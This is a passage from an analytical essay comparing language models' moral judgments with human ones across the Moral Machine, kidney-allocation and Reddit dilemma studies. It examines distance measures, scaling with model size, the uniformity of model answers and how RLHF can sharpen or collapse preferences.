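The median open-source model is no closer to people than random choice would be, and the median proprietary model is only about a fifth closer. A model can be far from people without choosing at random. Claude 3 Opus spares humans over pets in about 95% of choices, but its distance is large because it takes the opposite side from people on several attributes. At the bottom of the table, Llama 3.1 8B, which tends to spare the smaller group, is about as far from people as a model that never disagrees with the majority on the six main contrasts.

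### What the distances consist of

A Euclidean distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, one for each attribute. Each squared difference reflects exaggeration, attenuation or reversal, so the squared distance can be split into three totals. The next table shows this split for the attributes on which Ahmad and Takemoto give a value, using the human figure they print beside each model. It counts "above 0.9" as 0.9 and "above 0.5" as 0.5.

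| Model | Exaggeration | Attenuation | Reversal | Square root of the total | Published distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus | 0.25 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.2 |

The rounded values reproduce the published distances fairly well, except for GPT-4o, where some of the distance must come from rounding or from status and inaction. More than four fifths of GPT-4's squared distance is exaggeration. About four fifths of the Claude models' squared distance is reversal, or 70% if the human AMCE for gender is 0.1 instead of 0.3. To be closer to people, GPT-4 mostly needs milder preferences. Milder preferences would help the Claude models too, but even with no preferences they would be no closer to people than the coin-flipper.

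Two models can be equally far from people in different ways. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models are about as far from people as GPT-4 is. But their AMCE for species is 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.6 for people, and their AMCE for legal crossing is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for people. Their preferences on these two attributes are close to people's in strength, so most of their distance must come from other attributes.

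A stable distance can hide a change in the same way. GPT-3.5's distance from people stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 through all its updates, while its preference for legal crossing fell from about twice the human strength to almost nothing. Both extremes differ from the human preference by roughly 0.3 or 0.4, and the distance squares these differences, so it doesn't show whether the preference was too strong or too weak.

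### Larger models and smaller distances

The most systematic use of the distance is Takemoto's 2026 study of 75 model configurations, which range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Larger models are closer to people. The relation is approximately

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer. The trend is clear but loose. Its $R^2$ is 0.50, so size accounts for about half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. A logarithmic curve fits almost as well as the power law (0.47), and the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, since their developers don't disclose them.

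Takemoto also fitted a regression that allows for differences between model families. With size as the only other predictor, a typical model's predicted distance from people is about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. The predicted distance therefore falls below the coin-flipper's at around 10 billion parameters.

Models below that size must reverse some human preferences or greatly exaggerate them, because a model that had every human preference at a tenth of its strength would still be closer to people than one that chose at random. Ahmad and Takemoto found clear reversals among small models. Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters has an AMCE of -0.4 for sparing larger groups, and the two smallest Llama 3.2 models slightly favour pets over humans. Larger models may be closer to people partly just because they get the direction of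 preferences right.

Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, mainly when they were small. The coefficients of Takemoto's full regression imply that extended reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no estimated benefit left by about 500 billion. Perhaps reasoning helps small models keep track of who dies in which case, and large models can keep track without it, but the distances alone can't confirm this.

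Distances from human preferences can't show that exaggeration shrinks with model size either. Suppose a small model's AMCEs are 0.3 times the human ones and a larger model's are 1.5 times the human ones. On the six attributes of the example, the small model's distance from people is 0.74 and the larger model's is 0.53. The distance falls by more than a quarter, even though the preferences go from much too weak to much too strong. A falling distance is therefore compatible with exaggeration that shrinks, stays constant or appears for the first time.

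Takemoto also found that distances vary less among large models than among small ones. He suggests that large models may converge on a shared moral profile or merely become more consistent. GPT-4 and the large Llama models have similar distances but different preferences, which is a reason to doubt the first explanation.

Takemoto's article analyses only the total squared distance between each model and people, so its scaling result supports the claim that larger models are closer to people overall, but not the claim that they are less extreme. Splitting each distance into exaggeration, attenuation and reversal, and plotting each part against model size, would show which parts shrink as models get larger. The data are available, since Takemoto has posted the nine AMCEs of every configuration on GitHub, next to the human ones.

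### Sharpening or different priorities

Even a perfect measure of exaggeration would leave open how it arises. A model might weigh the attributes exactly as people do and merely be more decisive. Or it might care about different things. A logistic choice model, a standard way to relate choice probabilities to several attributes at once, can express the difference:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k)$$

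Here $p$ is the probability of sparing the first group, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. Each $x_i$ is 1 if attribute $i$ favours that group, -1 if it favours the other, and 0 if the groups don't differ on it. The weights $w_i$ are the priorities, and $\beta$ is the decisiveness. Sharpening means raising $\beta$ without changing the weights.

Doubling $\beta$ squares the odds. People spare humans over pets at odds of 4 to 1, so a model twice as decisive would do it at 16 to 1, or in 94% of choices. A 55% majority among people would grow only to 60%. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect on a model's own probabilities, because halving the temperature doubles the log-odds.

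If GPT-4 were just a sharpened version of people, one factor should turn all the human log-odds into GPT-4's. For an AMCE of $A$, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{1+A}{1-A}$, which gives these factors:

| Side favoured by humans | GPT-4 and human AMCE | Factor | GPT-4o and human AMCE | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | above 0.9 and 0.6 | at least 2.1 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 2.1 |
| the larger group | above 0.9 and 0.6 | at least 2.1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.0 |
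| legal crossing | 0.6 and 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 2.6 |
| females | 0.4 and 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.0 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 and 0.1 | 5.5 | above 0.5 and 0.1 | at least 5.5 |
| the young | – | – | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.4 |
| the fit | -0.1 and 0.2 | opposite sign | -0.1 and 0.2 | opposite sign |

For GPT-4, a factor of 2.2 fits well on species, number and legal crossing but fails on the rest. It would give AMCEs of about 0.2 for females and for pedestrians, but the actual values are 0.4 and 0.5. It would also give 0.4 for the fit, but GPT-4 slightly favours the large. No single factor comes close to fitting GPT-4o, because it is more decisive than people about pets and less decisive about age.

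Rounding weakens some of this evidence. The human AMCE of 0.1 for gender could be 0.15 and GPT-4's 0.4 could be 0.35, which would lower the factor for females to 2.4, close to 2.2. If the human value is 0.3, as in Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison with the Claude models, the factor is only 1.4. The factor for pedestrians stays above 3 however the values were rounded. The case for changed priorities in GPT-4 therefore rests mainly on pedestrians and fitness.

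A more basic difficulty is that the logistic model describes single dilemmas, while an AMCE is an average over many different ones. Every dilemma that sets pedestrians against passengers also contrasts the groups on something else, such as species or age. Suppose people spare humans over pets in 83% of choices when the humans are on foot and the pets are in the car, and in 77% when the positions are reversed. Pedestrians then survive in 83% and 23% of these dilemmas, or 53% on average, which gives an AMCE of 0.06. If the log-odds are multiplied by 2.2, the humans survive in 97% and 93%, and the pedestrian AMCE *falls* to about 0.04. It falls because the strong preference for humans now decides nearly every choice, so the weak preference for pedestrians has less effect on who survives.

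This makes GPT-4's preference for pedestrians harder to explain by sharpening. In a rough calculation over all six kinds of dilemma, with weights that reproduce the rounded human AMCEs, multiplying the log-odds by 2.2 raises the pedestrian AMCE from 0.1 to only about 0.14. GPT-4's value is 0.5. Even unlimited sharpening would raise it to only about 0.17, because being on foot would then decide only the dilemmas between males and females, where the other contrast is weaker still. The match on legal crossing is also partly luck, since the same calculation predicts about 0.4 and GPT-4 has 0.6. GPT-4 seems to give more weight than people do to where the groups are and whether they obey the signal, rather than just applying human weights more firmly.

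Averaging also complicates the argument from fitness, because sharpening can reverse an average preference even though it can never reverse the preference in a single dilemma. Suppose people spare the fit 99% of the time in a quarter of the dilemmas and 40% of the time in the rest. The average is 55%, an AMCE of 0.1. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.2 raises the 99% to almost 100% and lowers the 40% to 29%, so the average drops to 47% and the AMCE becomes negative. If the rounded values are exact, this can't explain GPT-4's share of 45%, because no mixture of dilemmas can bring a human share of 60% below one half at that factor. But it could explain small reversals in other models.

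The human figures average over people as well as dilemmas. If 80% of respondents always spare the humans and 20% always spare the pets, the log-odds for the whole sample don't describe any individual respondent, and making each respondent more decisive wouldn't change their answers.

Fitting the logistic model to individual answers would avoid averaging over dilemmas. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* includes the dilemmas generated for GPT-4 and its responses, in the same layout as the human data. With about 9,500 usable answers from GPT-4, a researcher could estimate weights for GPT-4 and for people from comparable dilemmas and test whether the two sets differ by more than a common factor.

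## Disagreement among people and repetition by models

Even a choice model fitted to single answers would average over people. The human AMCEs pool about 17 answers each from 2.3 million visitors, while a model's AMCE comes from one system that answered thousands of dilemmas. To say that the model has the stronger preference, we need to know what individual preferences make up the human average, and whether the people and the model would each give the same answers if asked again.

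### What a population AMCE conceals

Suppose that 80% of the answers to every dilemma between people and pets spare the people. Very different populations could produce this result:

| Population | AMCE | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% always spare the people, 20% always spare the pets | 0.6 | 100% | 68% |
| everyone spares the people with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 68% | 68% |
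| half always spare the people, half do so with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 68% |

Only a second answer from the same person tells these populations apart. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ spares the people, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over everyone, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within people}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{between people}}$$

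The total variance is 0.16 in all three populations. All of it lies between people when the camps are fixed, and within people when everyone has the same probability of 0.8. In the mixed population, 0.12 lies within people and 0.04 between them.

GPT-4's AMCE for species is above 0.9. Whether that makes it more one-sided than individual people depends on this split. If people fall into fixed camps, each person has an AMCE of 1 or -1, and GPT-4 is slightly less one-sided than any of them. If everyone has a 0.8 probability of sparing the people, each person has an AMCE of 0.6, and GPT-4 is more one-sided than any of them. The Moral Machine has too few repeated answers from the same visitor to show which case is closer to the truth.

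### How many people, or how strongly

An AMCE also combines how many people favour an option with how much weight they give it. Political scientists have argued about this because they use AMCEs to study how voters choose between candidates. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most respondents prefer, even if every respondent is rational.

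For example, suppose 40% of respondents to crash dilemmas always spare the young. The other 60% would rather spare the elderly, but they put the traffic signal first and consider age only when both groups have the same signal. If the signals differ in half of the dilemmas, and favour young and old equally often, these respondents spare the young in a quarter of their choices. The young then survive in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of all choices. The AMCE is 0.1 in favour of the young, although most respondents would rather spare the elderly.

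Bansak and colleagues defend the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They argue that election researchers want to know how much an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and that the AMCE measures this. Votes depend on how much people care as well as on which side they favour. Even if nearly all right-handed voters preferred a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, handedness would decide almost no votes, so its AMCE would be close to zero. They accept that the AMCE doesn't give the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute, but they consider that fraction practically impossible to estimate from a conjoint experiment of ordinary size.

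The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which question matters. For language models, the defence supports the literal reading of the Moral Machine results, which is that GPT-4 spares people over pets in a larger share of choices than human respondents do. It doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 holds this preference more strongly than most individual people do.

A population's AMCE implies a minimum share of people who hold the preference, because a single person's AMCE can't exceed 1. An AMCE of 0.6 for humans over pets requires at least 60% of people to favour humans on average. For age (0.49), the minimum is just under half. An AMCE of 0.1, the lower of the two human values for gender, could come from as few as 10% of people. The human AMCE for fitness is 0.2, so a model that "reverses" this preference might still agree with most individual respondents.

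### Asking the same question many times

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much answers varied by comparing many responses to the same questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They took human answers from three earlier studies and put the same questions to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

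In one of the human studies, all respondents saw the same 14 pairs of patients. Each profile gave the patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. The two patients differed in one of these in nine pairs, and in two or three in the other five. Each model went through the 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1, in the original order and with its earlier answers in its context.

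| Respondents | Answers against the respondents' own majority |
|---|---|
| Humans | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24% |

These percentages measure how much the answers vary, not which patient was chosen. A model that always chose the patient most people reject would therefore score 0%. Llama's 0.24% is two answers out of 840, and the shares that Dickerson and colleagues report for each pair show that both went against Llama's usual choice.

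The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the shares printed for that model imply a figure of 6% or 7%. For GPT-4o, the printed shares imply about 0.1% instead of 2.98%. Neither the omission nor the discrepancy changes the basic result. Two randomly chosen people would disagree on 17% to 29% of the pairs, depending on how the minority answers are distributed, while two runs of Llama would disagree on less than 0.5%.

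The models' answers vary little, and the variation is concentrated in a few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro split its answers 58 to 42 on one pair and gave the same answer at least 93% of the time on each of the other 13.

A model can give the same answer 60 times without holding the preference firmly. When the researchers described the second patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs. Asking the questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in about 6 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences stayed the same after every such change. Nearly all the switches were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

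The researchers also tried other temperatures, with ten runs each. GPT-4o still answered unanimously on 12 of the 14 pairs at temperature 2. In two of the pairs, most models chose one patient at temperature 1 and the other at 0 and 2. Temperature alone should not cause this reversal, because it never changes which of two answers is more probable. Something else, such as the order of the patients, may have differed between the runs.

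### Clear cases and contested ones

Models side with the majority in clear cases, and their uniform answers could simply mean that they always do. One of the human studies included pairs in which one patient was better off on every attribute. More than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models reliably did too.

The same study included dilemmas designed to divide people. Dickerson and colleagues compared the answers of 150 people to these dilemmas with 30 answers from each model. In several dilemmas, most models favoured the patient whom most people did not. The models often refused to trade off a patient's serious crimes against either drinking or having dependent children, even where people were willing to. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting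 list and obesity.

In the contested cases, models often turned a slight human preference for one patient into a strong preference for the other. This isn't exaggeration, which would turn a 55% preference into something close to 100% for the same patient. But when people split 55 to 45, siding with the minority is not itself a large departure from human opinion. With 150 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so even the direction of such a majority is uncertain. The largest difference is that a model can choose the same patient almost every time where people are close to evenly divided.

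Disagreement also appeared in pairs of patients who differed in a single attribute. Models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more.

### When one attribute decides

The remaining human study helps explain why models and people differ when attributes conflict. It used eight patient profiles, combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Each of 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs once, and each model judged every pair 30 times.

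All the models agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked profiles. For the profiles in between, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite. Dickerson and colleagues found that some models based their choices on a single attribute, almost regardless of the other two. The two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker.

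The win rates published for each profile show how strict these rules were. Among the 28 pairs, 16 set a young patient against an old one, and 16 set a light drinker against a heavy one. The percentages below follow from the win rates at temperature 1:

| Respondent | Young patient chosen over old | Light drinker chosen over heavy |
|---|---|---|
| *strict rule: age first, then drinking* | *100%* | *75%* |
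| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 95% |
| *strict rule: drinking first, then age* | *75%* | *100%* |

The dominant attribute determined nearly every choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the heavier drinker in about 7% of the relevant pairs, though Dickerson and colleagues say it "invariably" chose the lighter drinker.

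In their overall ranking, people placed a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks above a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer, but the DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient. If most people would also choose the older patient when comparing these two directly, sharpening can't explain the models' choice, because sharpening the human weights would only make people's choice more certain. In that case, the models must weigh the attributes differently.

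### Offering a coin flip

The models' answers might have varied little partly because the models had no way to express hesitation. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the pairs. Most models hardly used it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used it most, still did so substantially less often than people.

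Models still rarely chose the third option when the researchers replaced the coin flip with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some models became slightly more indecisive when they could not see their earlier answers, but the pattern was rigid. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always chose to flip a coin in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin flip almost every time, but this is poor evidence of moral hesitation because much of their output was gibberish.

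If 30% of people choose the coin flip in every pair, they may all agree that the pair is a close call, which is different from disagreeing about which patient to favor. Without the coin option, each of them has to pick a patient, and their picks may look like disagreement. This may explain some of the minority answers, which were 17.31% of answers in the forced-choice experiment.

### Everyday dilemmas

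In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on conflicts more ordinary than kidney allocation or crashing cars. They took the conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts, then discarded every post that it still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers dropped comments that blamed everyone, blamed no one or asked for more information, so every verdict was either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

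They then asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and measured the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the people's share. The average gap was about 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the best Claude models. A panel that drew its answers from different models had a slightly smaller gap, 0.22.

The gap was small where 90% or more of the commenters agreed and grew as agreement fell. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Russo and colleagues observed that the models often settled on a single verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

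Uniform answers alone would produce this pattern. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95 to 5, and of 0.5 when they split evenly. The growing gap is therefore evidence that models' answers vary too little, but not that models have special difficulty understanding contested dilemmas.

The size of the gap also shows that models did not always repeat the same verdict. On an evenly split dilemma, a gap of 0.34 means that a model gives its preferred verdict about 84% of the time. Some of the gap is due to chance, because with 32 answers from people and 32 from the model, a model with exactly the same probabilities as people would still show an average gap of about 0.1 on such dilemmas.

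People and models also wrote a short justification for each verdict. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories, with the help of a language model trained to identify values in text. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

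The researchers also measured how evenly mentions were distributed across values within each dilemma, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, and the difference was larger in the more ambiguous dilemmas. So models tend to cite the values that people cite most, but far more often. Some of this difference may come from writing style, since each human comment on a dilemma usually has a different author, while a model's comments share one style.

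### Models that repeat themselves but disagree with one another

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) suggests that a model can give the same verdict repeatedly even when some other models would disagree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum to four models, three times each. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information.

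| Model | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.6% |

Agreement between different models was much lower, averaging 70.8% and ranging from 63.4% to 77.3% depending on the pair. In this respect the models resemble the fixed camps described earlier, because each model mostly repeats its own verdict and verdicts differ between models.

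The temperature of 0.4 probably contributed to the high repetition. A model that chooses one of two verdicts 80% of the time at temperature 1 chooses it about 97% of the time at 0.4. The chance of three identical verdicts rises from 52% to 91%. The figures in the table might therefore be noticeably lower at the temperature of 1 used in the kidney study.

Language models can agree with one another more than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 with human annotators on 500 short moral questions. The models gave the same answer as one another 91.2% of the time on average, slightly more often than the annotators did (88.1%). The difference was larger for the moral principles they picked as reasons for their answers. On the commonsense questions, the overlap between selections, on a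 scale from 0 to 1, was 0.687 among the models and 0.420 among the annotators.

Much of the contrast with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results probably comes from differences in the questions. Machidon and colleagues chose short, clear items, most with two possible answers, while the Reddit posts are long accounts of personal conflicts with five possible verdicts. The studies also tested different models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to newer models having become more alike.

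The Reddit experiment also shows that getting the same answer repeatedly reveals little about how firm a model's judgment is. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated a question exactly. But in a sample of 100 posts, 39% of its verdicts changed when they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. Retelling the stories from a different point of view changed 17.2% of its verdicts.

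The models' reluctance to abstain also depends on how researchers ask. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no instruction to judge it, 21% of the responses assigned no blame, compared with at most 2% in two versions that required a verdict. The 21% is approximate because a separate model classified the free-form responses, and human annotators agreed on only about two thirds of a sample. Still, it suggests that models abstain more often when nobody asks them for a verdict, which the coin-flip experiment could not detect.

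### One model against a crowd

One objection to all of these comparisons is that a model is a single respondent, so it's unfair to expect its answers to vary as much as a crowd's. A person who thinks younger patients should come first would also choose the younger patient each time. If we asked her 60 times and compared her answers with those of 60 strangers, she too would seem to have suppressed human disagreement.

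In terms of the variance formula above, repeated answers from one model measure variation within a respondent, while answers from many people also include variation between respondents. A model's answers could therefore be much more uniform than a crowd's without being more uniform than a typical person's repeated answers.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they want to know whether the answers of a system in use match the distribution of human judgments, and that they aren't treating the model as a population. The match matters when many people consult the same system. They add that models failed to imitate individuals. They showed each model 20 decisions by one person and asked it to predict that person's next 20. Models predicted between 51% and 64% correctly, barely better than without the examples. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82%.

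The reply works for claims about the effects of using a model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face one of the 14 kidney decisions. If each asked a different person, about 170 of those people would choose the less popular patient. If they all asked Llama 3.3 70B, about two hospitals would get an answer other than its usual one. It doesn't matter here whether a single person would be equally consistent, because no single person would make all 1,000 decisions.

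The failed imitation doesn't support the claim that models are more decisive than individual people. It shows that models are poor at copying a particular person from examples, not that this person would give varied answers if asked again. The neural network's success even lends the objection some support, because 20 of a person's decisions were enough to predict most of the others, so people seem to follow fairly regular rules of their own. These rules also overlap a lot. A single neural network trained on everyone's decisions reached about 77% in a similar test, only 5 or 6 percentage points lower.

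A fairer comparison would be between a group of models and a group of people, and the kidney study's printed shares allow a rough one. If we pool eight of the nine models with equal weight, about 9% of the answers go against the pooled majority. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro raises this to about 12%, but its rows may be in the wrong order, because they show it preferring an older patient and a drinker, while the text says models generally did the opposite. Either way, the models as a group are less divided than people are (17%), but the difference is much smaller than when we compare people with one model at a time.

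Almost all the disagreement among the eight models comes from pairs in which the patients have different numbers of dependents. In the seven pairs without such a difference, only about 0.3% of the pooled answers go against the majority. Similarly, combining models into a panel in Russo and colleagues' study narrowed the gap to human opinion only slightly. Variation between models is therefore a partial answer to the objection, but it doesn't reproduce the variation between people.

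The objection is stronger against the finding that one attribute dominates a model's choices. A crowd can appear to balance several attributes even if none of its members do. If 60% of people always put age first and 40% always put drinking first, the group will seem to weigh one against the other. Dickerson and colleagues compare each model with the combined choices of 289 people. Each person judged all 28 pairs, so a researcher could check how many followed a rule as strict as DeepSeek's.

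## Why models answer more uniformly than people

Language models first learn from text by people who disagree about moral questions, so the models' uniform answers are puzzling. In this first stage, a model learns to predict the next word, and training rewards it for reproducing whatever split the text contains. The penalty at each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose 80% of writers would spare the people and 20% the pets. A model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50, while a more confident model, with 0.95 and 0.05, averages 0.64. Takemoto suggested that models make uncompromising choices because training often rewards confident predictions, but he didn't test this, and it doesn't fit the first stage.

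Better explanations concern post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and the way researchers ask their questions.

### Rewards for matching individual people

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and a developer scores a model by how often it gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person. A model that always answers A matches 80% of the time. A model that answers A 80% of the time, as people do, matches only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If a share $h$ of people prefer A and the model answers A with probability $q$, the match rate is

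$$qh + (1-q)(1-h) = (1-h) + q(2h-1)$$

If a model is scored on matching a randomly chosen person's answer, its expected score rises with its probability $q$ of answering A whenever the share $h$ of people who choose A is above one half. Always answering A is therefore the best policy even for a 51% majority, but the incentive is weaker in contested dilemmas. With a 55% majority, always answering A scores 4.5 percentage points higher than copying the human split, compared with 12 points higher for an 80% majority.

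*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports this trade-off between accuracy and spread in models that answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as particular respondents. The most accurate model, a version of the open model Tulu 3 with extra training on the survey, matched the respondent's answer 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the spread of the human ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, without such training, kept 73% of the spread but matched the respondent's answer only 38.4% of the time.

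The trade-off also occurs with much simpler statistical methods. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest predicted people's survey answers from limited information about them. Its answers had a variance ratio of 0.72 relative to the human answers, within the language models' range of 0.67 to 0.85. When any method predicts individuals' answers from little information, its predictions shift towards typical answers.

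However, nobody asks a model to predict a particular person's answers in the Moral Machine test, so this explanation applies there only if the model learned in training to give the majority's answer by default. It also predicts that a model will side with the majority in every dilemma, which doesn't fit the reversals on fitness and status.

### Tuning on ratings

A more direct route to uniform answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns a score $r$ for each answer that accounts for their choices:

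$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For two possible answers, with $q$ the original probability of A and $p$ the new one, the quantity to maximise is

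$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the original odds by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. The table applies this to raters of whom 80% always prefer A:

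| Original odds for A | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 (94%) | 64 to 1 (98.5%) | over 99.99% |
| 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 16 to 1 (94%) | over 99.99% |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | over 99.99% |
| 1 to 16 | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 1 (50%) | over 99.99% |

In the first row, the original model already has the human odds from its training text, and tuning applies the same preference again. When the original odds are even and the penalty weight is 1, the result matches the human share exactly. The last two rows show that tuning can also leave a preference weaker than the raters', or even reversed, if the original model leaned the other way and the penalty is strong.

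Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this bias exists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, a 51% majority among raters is enough for the trained model to give the majority's answer every time. The penalty prevents this but ties the result to the original model. If the original model gives A odds of 99 to 1 and the raters are evenly divided, the odds stay at 99 to 1. Even if 80% of raters prefer B, the trained model chooses A about 96% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, *preference collapse*.

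They looked for the conditions of collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of responses to the same prompt, the original model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much less extreme. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, because every extra word multiplies a response's probability by another number below one. Length shouldn't matter much in the Moral Machine test, where the two answers, "Case 1" and "Case 2", are equally long.

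The formula predicts pure sharpening in one special case, where the original model has the human odds in every dilemma and the raters have the same preferences. Tuning then multiplies all log-odds by $1 + 1/\beta$. The factor of 2.2 that roughly fits GPT-4 on species, number and legal crossing would correspond to a penalty weight of about 0.8. This is only suggestive, since the same factor doesn't fit the results for pedestrians and fitness. The formula also describes the end point of training, and developers may stop before reaching it. Raters may also never have compared answers to crash dilemmas, in which case the model's choices there come from what it learned on other questions.

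### Models before and after post-training

If post-training causes the uniformity, the same model should give more varied answers before it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with artificial tasks. They asked models to answer at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times. They then measured how far the answers were from the target. For two options, this distance is the difference between the actual and requested share of A. The averages over five tasks were:

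| Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Some results differed from the averages. Llama got better at the 70–30 task after post-training, while the tuned versions of Mistral and Qwen were each off by 0.30, the error they would have if they always answered A.

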